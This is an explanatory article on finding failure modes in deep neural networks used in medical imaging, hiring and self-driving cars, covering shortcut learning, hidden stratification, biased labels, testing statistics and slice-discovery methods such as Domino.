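# Diagnosing the Failures of Deep Neural Networks in Medicine, Law, Public Services and Driving

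## What a failure mode is, and two ways to look for one

A deep neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. Hospitals use these networks to read X-rays, employers use them to sort job applications, and self-driving cars use them to recognise what is on the road. A network can score well on average and still fail on one kind of patient or road. It can also reach right answers by relying on patterns that won't hold at another hospital. Diagnosing a network means finding out where it goes wrong and why.

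This is harder than debugging ordinary software, which is a list of instructions that one programmer writes and another can read. For a deep network, programmers write only the learning procedure. The network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a program gives the network an X-ray that a doctor has already labeled with the correct answer, compares the network's output with that answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for thousands of images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers of an image network may learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into whole objects.

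Training produces a file of numbers, about five million for a small image network. The file contains the whole rule, and a computer can apply it to a new X-ray in a moment. But no line in the file is a readable instruction such as "look for the edge of the lung". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the inner workings of today's general-purpose models as "poorly understood".

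### Errors that recur

A *failure mode* is a recurring, describable way in which a model goes wrong, as opposed to a single error. For example, a model might miss fractures whenever the patient wears a plaster cast. A hospital that knows this can send those patients to a radiologist.

To describe a failure mode, people usually start from a *slice*, a subset of cases that share a describable feature, such as chest X-rays of patients over 80. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal test for when a slice counts as a failing one. Write ℓ for the penalty the model incurs on a case (zero for a perfect answer, more for a worse one). The slice fails if

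average ℓ within the slice > average ℓ over all cases + ε,

where ε is a margin that the tester picks. The definition also asks that the cases in the slice be as coherent as possible. Without that condition, anyone could sweep all the model's errors into one pile, call it a slice with a 100% error rate, and learn nothing.

An invented example shows how much a slice can matter. Suppose a hospital tests a model that looks for collapsed lungs, using X-rays of 1,000 patients who all have one. Of these patients, 800 already have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and 200 do not.

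| Invented example | Patients | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain in place | 800 | 760 (95%) | 40 |
| No chest drain | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 120 |

The model detects 88% of collapsed lungs overall. Because a drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, doctors have already found the condition in the 800 patients who have a drain. The model is therefore most useful for the other 200, but it misses two in five of them. This fifth of the patients accounts for two-thirds of the misses.

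The 88% also depends on which patients were in the test, because it is a weighted average (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%). If 950 of the 1,000 patients had drains, the score would rise to about 93% with no change in the model. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would fall to 60%.

Now suppose that nobody had recorded which patients had drains. The hospital would see only the 88%. This is *hidden stratification*, where a good average masks poor performance on an unlabelled slice of the data. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* and measured such a gap in real chest X-rays. They also expect the problem to affect seriously ill patients, because serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease and so tends to form a small slice that barely changes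 the average.

### Shortcuts and unintended bias

The model probably does so much better on images with a drain because it learned to detect the drain. Most of the training images that showed a collapsed lung also showed a drain, which is easy to pick out, and training favours whatever lowers the error. A *shortcut* is a cue like this one, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task.

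*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for problems that different fields had called dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. One example is a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. It scored well because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

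Shortcuts have kept turning up since, including in models for COVID-19, and some are very simple. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound* reports an audit of 11,223 photographs of the retina. Every picture of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, came from a collection with images 1,024 pixels wide, while all pictures in the other six categories came from collections with images 512 pixels wide. A rule that used only the width correctly separated diabetic retinopathy from the rest in all but two images. This proves that a shortcut was available, but a high score cannot show whether a particular network used it.

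A model has *unintended bias* when it systematically treats groups of people differently in a way its developers did not intend and the task does not justify. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a test on retinal images in which the rate at which a model missed retinopathy differed by 43% between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 60 to 80, and by 3% between men and women. Sometimes the cause is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues recount how Amazon built a hiring tool from past human decisions and found that it preferred men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women college. A model may also do badly on a group because its training data contained few examples of that group. The two causes need different remedies, and the size of a gap does not show which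 one produced it.

### Three questions, two kinds of method

It helps to ask separately whether a model fails, on which cases, and why. In the invented example, the model fails for 12% of patients, mostly those without a drain. It may fail because it relies on the drain, but that is less certain. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat finding a failing group and explaining its failure as separate challenges. They criticise earlier methods that use a second AI model to describe the group in words, because the description may have little to do with how the model under test reached its answers.

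A *behavioural test* uses only a model's inputs and outputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe three sorts. A tester can compare scores across slices, score the model on data that differ from the training data in some known way, such as photographs from a new camera, or change one thing about a single case and see whether the output changes. These tests show whether a model fails and on which cases, at least among the cases somebody thought to try. The third sort can also partly identify the cause, if the tester already suspects it. For example, if erasing the drain from an X-ray changes the output from "collapsed lung" to "normal", the output depended on the drain in that X-ray.

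*Interpretability* methods try to explain why a model produces an output. They use the model's internal values, or its gradients (measures of how much the output would change if some number changed slightly), to identify what the output depends on. They are promising because they might reveal an unsuspected cue before it leads to a visible mistake.

How a network reaches its outputs matters even when the outputs are right, because people only ever check some of them. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels would get all these pictures right, so testing the network on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule it learned. When the experimenters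 moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

Real medical models show something similar. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten models for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of their final stage of training. The ten scored similarly on an ordinary test, but their scores spread out on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. For each of the four familiar cameras, the probabilities from two of the models matched the true rate of disease about equally well, but for the new camera the quality of the match was quite different between the two.

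Models with similar scores can also disagree about individual patients even when the camera stays the same. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 medical-imaging models in batches that varied only in their random start. Nearly all the models in their main experiments were statistically indistinguishable from the best of their batch. Yet the share of cases on which models in a batch disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell images to 50% for one set of breast ultrasounds. Statistically indistinguishable models may not be equally accurate, though. In one ultrasound batch, accuracies differed by up to 16%, but the test set was too small to show that the difference was real.

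Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle rule of thumb. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks with identical behaviour. Each network draws a single picture, a skull, by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the researchers trained the other in the standard way to produce the same picture. The evolved network had comparatively tidy, reusable internal parts, while the trained one represented the same concepts in redundant, tangled pieces.

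This toy example weakens the case for looking inside a model in one respect. If two models give the same output on every possible input, someone who only uses them and never retrains them has no reason to care how they differ inside. But nobody can run a medical model on every possible X-ray, so its mechanism matters as a guide to how it will behave on the ones no one has tried.

It is much less certain whether interpretability can supply that guide. Lee and colleagues give the example of a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and writes *el doctor*. Spanish requires a gender, so the masculine is a valid choice, and we cannot tell from one sentence whether the program chose it because it links doctors with men. Suppose a researcher then finds a unit inside the network that controls the masculine form. If every doctor in the training text was a man and every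 man a doctor, the unit may be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and all the evidence fits both readings. The researcher can only tell them apart by testing the program on sentences about female doctors or men who are not doctors, so the explanation from inside the network still needs a behavioural test to confirm it.

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's insides should be open to disproof, be reproducible, and predict what the model will do on new inputs. They judge that none of four common families of method meets all three standards. Theirs is a position paper, but others have urged similar caution based on experiments. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, compared models that gave the same answer, using attribution maps, which score each part of an input by its estimated influence on the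 output. The maps often differed, which suggests that the models used different evidence, but the researchers do not treat this as proof of what caused the answers. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, ran a set of shortcut detectors on artificial data with no shortcut in it, and three of the detectors gave false alarms every time.

### High stakes, and who knows what

A domain is high-stakes when a wrong output can harm someone's health, livelihood or legal rights. Governments use roughly similar definitions. A White House memorandum for federal agencies, quoted in Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, applies extra requirements when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal force or another significant effect, for instance on people's health and safety. The European Union instead lists specific uses, including employment,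 education, law enforcement, credit and insurance, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations for these listed uses begin on 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Driving is also high-stakes because a failure can kill someone.

The American test depends on what the human in charge does. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from OPM, the US government's personnel office, an AI output is generally not the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Evaluating the logic is the hardest of these steps when the system is a deep network.

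Finding a failure mode is hard partly because the relevant knowledge sits with different people. Developers know where the training data came from and how they trained the model, and they can rerun it on altered inputs or inspect its internal values, but they may not know what a chest drain signifies. *Domain experts*, people trained in the field where the model is used, such as radiologists or lawyers, know which cues are legitimate and which mistakes are dangerous. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist noticed the missing drains while looking through the cases a model had missed. An eye doctor studying the retinal photographs, however, would have had little reason to ask how many pixels wide the files were, a question a developer would be more likely to ask.

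Neither kind of knowledge is complete. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter in the clinic do not always match the patient information developers have. Experts can list the important slices in advance, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that they can list only the ones they think of, and a new treatment may leave marks on images that no existing list covers. Both groups may miss some failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) studies those that arise from properties of the image signal itself, which hospital records leave out and a person looking at the X-ray may be unable to see.

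## What test results can establish statistically

A behavioural test runs a model on a limited number of cases, and people use the result to judge how it will do on all the others. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 300 X-rays and it makes no mistakes. How high could its real failure rate still be?

Call the real rate p. The model gets one case right with probability 1 − p, and it gets n independent cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

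(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model reads 300 X-rays without error, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/300, or 1%. The test cannot distinguish a perfect model from one that fails one patient in 110. The hospital would need 30,000 cases without error to lower the bound to one in 10,000. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of cases, so 300 cases with one error rule out only rates above 1.6%.

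The "95% confidence" in this bound means that a model that fails 1% of the time or more would get through 300 cases without error at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the model being tested fails less than 1% of the time, because that chance also depends on how good such models usually are.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the model will meet in use. Three X-rays each from 100 patients provide less information than one each from 300 patients. If the model is tested on 300 patients with chest drains and never fails, the results do not show how often it fails on patients without them.

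### How many miles would be enough?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research institute RAND, applied this formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

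Google's project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the total had passed 300 million by late October.

A real fleet has now passed the RAND distance, but the formula also requires zero deaths. Waymo counts crashes that cause death or serious injury together. It reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies that about 58 were expected and three happened. One death, whoever was at fault, would raise the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

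The national death rate is also a rough benchmark for city taxis, because it covers every kind of road and includes motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the overall rate. Waymo advises against comparing its cars with a national average because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people. Suppose they really cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause D deaths, the cars cause 0.8D on average, and chance moves that count up or down with a standard deviation of √(0.8D). For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 1.645 standard deviations:

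0.2D = 1.645 × √(0.8D), so D ≈ 54.

Human drivers take about 5 billion miles to cause 54 deaths. Even over that distance the cars would have only an even chance of passing the test, since about half the time they would have worse luck than their average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of passing takes 11 billion miles. Commoner events need much less driving, as their figures show:

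| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, to match that rate | Miles to show a 20% lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises calculations of this kind for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The 275-million-mile figure doesn't use the bell curve, and the 5-billion-mile figure assumes more than 40 deaths, enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. But the criticism does apply to a much safer car. A car that caused a fifth as many deaths per mile as human drivers would average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, and would still have a 45% chance of failing a test that allows no deaths.

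Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to deaths. That still looks right, but the evidence on serious injuries is now strong. With three crashes observed, the 95% interval for the underlying average is about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is far below the 58 expected of human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers.

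Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires assuming that similar crashes cause both. That is plausible, but the mileage does not prove it. The results also do not apply to every road. The five areas in Waymo's figures get little snow, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand.

### Small slices

When a hospital or a carmaker asks about one slice, most of its data drop out of the calculation. Suppose a model is right on 40 of the 50 cases in a slice, or 80%. Score each case 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A single score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the model's accuracy, and averaging n independent scores divides that by √n. A 95% interval extends 1.96 of these units either way:

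1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11.

The model's real accuracy on the slice could therefore be between about 69% and 91%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. The formula is an approximation and is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. If the model gets all 50 cases right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but by the 3/n rule the failure rate could still be as high as 6%.

In the invented collapsed-lung example, the model detected 60% of 200 cases without a drain, with a confidence interval of 53% to 67%, which is clearly worse than 95%. If the hospital had tested only ten such patients and the model had detected six, the interval would have run from roughly 30% to 90%, too wide to tell whether the model was missing most of these patients or one in ten.

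Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 12 collisions with other vehicles at intersections that set off an airbag, where human drivers would have had 241. For head-on collisions, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even in a test this large, nobody can yet tell from these counts whether the cars avoid head-on crashes better than people do.

### Testing many slices at once

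At the usual 5% threshold, a tester accepts a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm on each comparison. If the tester checks 100 slices and the model does equally well on all of them, an average of five will still look significantly worse than the rest. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The tester can correct for this with a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of the 100 slices is tested at 0.05%. The chance of any false alarm is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it stays at or below 5%. But the correction also makes the test miss more real failures. For a model with 90% accuracy and slices of 200 cases, a slice would ordinarily be flagged at about 3.5 points below average. After the correction, it has to be about 7 points below. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure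 is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, so it catches more real failures but also flags a few false ones.

The other remedy is to check suspicious slices on fresh data. If five of the 100 harmless slices look bad in the first batch, and the tester checks only those five in a second batch, an average of 0.25 will look bad again. Fresh data also correct exaggerated estimates of how badly a model fails. If a model's real accuracy is 80% on each of 100 slices, and each slice has 50 cases, the worst slice will typically score about 66% by chance alone, then about 80% on new cases.

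Holding back cases for a second batch makes small slices even smaller. If the tester uses that batch to choose what to test next, it can no longer serve as fresh data for the next test. These limits matter particularly for slice discovery, because an algorithm may try thousands of groupings before it reports one.

### Models that tie on the test

Developers usually report a *held-out score*, which is accuracy on cases set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. The equation x + y = 10 is underspecified because many pairs of numbers satisfy it. Similarly, when a network has millions of weights and far fewer training images, many different settings of the weights can fit those images.

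Their experiment covered image recognition, medical imaging, language and predictions from health records. For each task, they trained the same kind of model repeatedly on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights. They confirmed that the held-out scores stayed about the same and gave the models *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to show whether a model has a particular property. In all four areas, models trained for the same task behaved differently on these tests. The ten retinal models that differed on images from an unfamiliar camera came from this work.

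Two models can be equally accurate and still show much of the disagreement that Lockfisch and colleagues found between statistically tied models. If each model diagnoses 80 of the same 100 patients correctly but they make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 40 patients.

D'Amour and colleagues look for a spread between copies as well as a drop in the average, because the spread helps identify the cause. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink predicted the label so well that any model trained for the best score on those images would use it, so retraining would reproduce the fault. When models can score equally well with or without a shortcut, some copies will learn it and others won't, which produces a spread.

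Suppose ten copies of a model, trained identically except for the random seed, all score 90% on held-out images. If all ten fall to 70% on 1,000 images from a new camera, the likely cause is the training data or the camera. If their scores range from 65% to 88%, the random seed determined how well each copy works with the new camera, because sampling error on 1,000 images is only about 3 points either way, too little to explain the range. A developer who trains only one copy can't tell these two cases apart.

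A test result applies only to the trained model that was tested. A hospital that installs a retrained version needs to run its stress tests again, even if the held-out score hasn't changed. Waymo's driving record has a similar weakness. The company assesses each new software release before it goes on the road, so its 271 million miles combine the records of several versions.

Held-out cases can also contain the same shortcut as the training data, as the pictures of stars and moons did. Lee and colleagues describe popular language tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences.

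### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the labels are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have heart disease, but their doctors recognised only 70 of the cases. A model that copies the doctors perfectly scores 100% accuracy against their diagnoses, though it misses 30 women with the disease. A better model that finds all 100 cases scores only 97%, because the test counts the 30 extra diagnoses as false alarms.

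Comparing a model's scores across groups does not reveal errors that the model shares with its test labels. If doctors recognised 90 out of 100 cases among men but missed three times as many among women, a model that copies their diagnoses would score 100% for both sexes when tested against those diagnoses, and the test would show no gap. Testing ten times as many patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Amazon's hiring tool had the same problem, because a preference for men counts as accuracy when the tool is measured against past hiring decisions that favoured men.

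The US road-safety regulator has estimated the size of one error in crash statistics, finding that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The estimate draws on insurance data and a national telephone survey as well as police files, which cannot reveal the missing crashes on their own. Waymo corrects for this underreporting and calculates 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, against 0.67 for its own cars, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the human figure would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo does not correct its benchmark for crashes that set off an airbag, because nobody has a comparable estimate for them.

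A tester who suspects biased labels therefore needs a second source that doesn't share the bias, such as biopsies or records of what later happened to the patients. These sources also have gaps. For example, doctors mostly biopsy people they suspect are ill, so patients whom everyone overlooked may be missing from the biopsy results too.

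## Finding groups of cases where a model fails

Hospitals keep the X-rays and diagnoses of past patients, and a tester can run a model on the unaltered X-rays to see which patients it misdiagnoses. The tester then needs a way to group the patients. Grouping them by hospital is an obvious first step, because the records already show where each patient was treated.

### Testing at another hospital

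*External validation* means testing a model on data from a place or time not represented in its training data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and Indiana University's patient care network. As far as they knew, nobody had yet checked whether networks that read X-rays work on images from elsewhere.

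They evaluated their networks by AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with pneumonia than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They computed every AUC on images not used in training.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both combined | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
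| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital network did worse at the other hospital than at its own. More strangely, the network in the bottom row scored 0.73 at one hospital and 0.81 at the other, but 0.93 on the two combined.

Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but 1% of the NIH images, so a rule could score well by ignoring the lungs and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. In the combined test, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the patients with pneumonia, and NIH about 80% of those without. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without, the rule ranks them correctly 0.92 × 0.80 = 74% of the time because the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from NIH. About 25% of the time both come from the same hospital, and guessing at random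 gets half of those pairs right. The total is an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart. The researchers trained a separate network to do that, and it identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from both hospitals. The metal token in the pneumonia example that Geirhos and colleagues recount was one clue, but the network could identify the hospital without it. The researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

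To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates had inflated the score, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the two hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and only 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The sets differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from, so this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the inflated score. But the test required control over the training data, which a hospital that buys a finished model doesn't have.

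Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, and some comparisons could have missed a real drop. At Mount Sinai, patients were labeled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which may also explain part of the difference between hospitals. The network trained on data from both hospitals had the largest drop but still scored highest in Indiana. A large drop shows that the original score was too optimistic, but the model may still be better than the alternatives.

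A network can learn a similar shortcut from one hospital's images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell Mount Sinai's emergency department images from those taken on its wards, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so the type of scanner was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images themselves.

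External validation can also miss a shortcut that is present at every test site. Doctors in many hospitals treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, so a network that detects drains instead of collapsed lungs might pass many external tests and still be of little use in an emergency department, where patients usually don't have a drain yet.

### Looking for slices within one collection

Finding a slice like "no chest drain" requires dividing up the patients in a way the records don't. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to do this. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the important subtypes in advance and labels every test image. In *error auditing*, an expert looks through the model's outputs for something the errors have in common. In the third, an algorithm groups the images.

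Schema completion revealed a weakness in a network that detects hip fractures. The network had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of the fractures in the test. A radiologist then labeled the fractures by type, which showed that the network had found only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures are presumably where a doctor most needs help, but they made up only 38 of the 643 fractures, so they hardly affected the average.

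A network that sorts X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal had a larger gap, with an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal implants but 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. The researchers doubt that even a gap this large matters much for patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

Researchers found the chest-drain slice by auditing errors. They used the same NIH image collection as Zech and colleagues, and a network that Zech had supplied. After a radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, he and his colleagues checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. The score was 22% higher in relative terms with a drain, consistent with the researchers' finding that hidden stratification can cause differences of over 20% on clinically important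 subsets.

When the network was set to clear half of the patients who didn't have a collapsed lung, it missed 1% of the collapsed lungs in patients with a drain and 15% in patients without one. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% of the time for those without.

Both methods take a lot of an expert's time, and an auditor may overlook a rare slice or fail to recognise what the errors share. The researchers therefore tried k-means, a simple clustering algorithm. A network represents each image as a list of numbers just before it produces its output. K-means divides these lists into a chosen number of clusters, so that each list is closer to the average of its own cluster than to that of any other. The researchers then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster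 showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster.

This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which slice they were looking for. The same method failed on the limb X-rays. Degenerative disease, the slice with the lowest score, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the other, a difference that few people would notice.

### Age, sex and race

Many hospitals record patients' age and sex, so testers can often compare a model's performance across age and sex groups without labeling anything new. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports on 3,456 networks trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The researchers first tested whether the networks had encoded the patient's age, sex or race. They froze each network and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict these attributes from the network's internal values. The probes' accuracy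 was well above chance, although the networks' task was only to detect disease.

A network may contain information about race without using it. But networks that encoded more information about age or race also tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Among networks that judged whether an X-ray was free of disease, how well a probe could predict age had a correlation of 0.82 with the gap between age groups. Among networks that detected fluid around the lungs, the same correlation for race was 0.71. Some gaps between age groups were as large as 30%. These correlations suggest that the networks used age and race as shortcuts, but some other difference between the networks could have caused both the stronger encoding and the larger gaps.

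The researchers then tried to remove the gaps by changing the training. One technique trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal values, and penalises the first network when the prediction is right. Several of these techniques worked at the original hospital. For example, networks trained in the ordinary way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20% between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, and the techniques closed this gap with little loss of accuracy.

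The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. The researchers tested the networks on five further collections of X-rays, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and looked at 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient attribute. For five of these combinations, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. For three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

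One network trained on X-rays from California was about equally likely to misclassify sick men and women as healthy. In Boston, this error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women and 0.8 points more common for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points. Testing the network only in California would not have revealed the problem.

A developer with data from only one hospital may have to pick a network to use at others. Across 42 tests at new hospitals, the researchers got smaller gaps between groups, on average, by picking the network whose internal values revealed the least about patients' groups than by picking the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. But encoding less about groups isn't always better. Sex affects the risk of breast cancer, for instance, so a network that ignored it would lose relevant information.

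Hospitals that buy AI products rarely see comparisons like these. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) reviewed published tests of commercial radiology products, found in a November 2024 search, in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*. They collected 545 studies of 252 products, according to *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, Osaka Metropolitan University's press release about the review. Only 77 of the studies, covering 52 products, reported patients' demographics and results by group, and such reporting has not become more common. Researchers who do compare groups may have too few patients. In tests of tuberculosis detectors, 67% of the reported datasets were at risk of being too small to compare men with women.

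Official product documents can be even less informative. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers products approved by Japan's regulator, none of which came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had results by make of scanner. One product for detecting lung nodules found 65% of them on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines, with 1.3 to 2.0 false alarms per patient depending on the make.

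### Slice discovery, step by step

*Slice discovery* algorithms sort a model's errors into candidate groups, or slices, without needing the groups to be defined in advance. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced one that works in three steps and also describes each slice in words.

Domino starts by turning every image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. The embeddings come from a separate model trained on pairs of images and text, such as X-rays and the radiologists' reports on them. That model places images and text in the same space, so an X-ray with a chest drain should end up close to the words "chest drain".

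Domino then fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a size, a centre and a spread. In Domino it also has a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of outputs from the model under test. For a case with embedding z, correct label y and model output ŷ, the weight of cluster j is

P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

The first factor is the share of cases in the cluster. The second is high if the image lies near the cluster's centre, and the part in brackets is high if the label and output are typical of the cluster. The algorithm alternates between assigning cases to clusters by these weights and re-estimating the clusters from their assigned cases, until the fit stops improving.

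The number γ sets how much the labels and outputs count. Suppose one cluster contains collapsed lungs without drains, where 90% of cases are labelled "collapsed" but the model outputs "collapsed" for only 20%. Another contains collapsed lungs with drains, where the figures are 90% and 95%. The clusters are the same size, and the model has missed a collapsed lung whose image lies equally close to both. With γ = 0, the two clusters get equal weight. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the first cluster is 16 times as likely. A higher γ therefore groups errors of the same type, but if it is too high, the images in a cluster may have little else in common.

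To name a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. For a cluster of collapsed-lung images, this removes what all such images share and leaves what distinguishes the cluster. Domino then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 problems with known answers, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each problem had a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model did worse. To create the slices, the researchers made one kind of case rare, gave some of its examples wrong labels, or tied the correct answer to an unrelated feature. Some models were real networks, and for others the researchers simulated outputs so that errors outside the chosen slice would be random.

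Domino found the slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In tests on photographs, its top-ranked phrase correctly named 35% to 41% of the slices, depending on their type, and the correct name was among its top ten phrases for about half of them.

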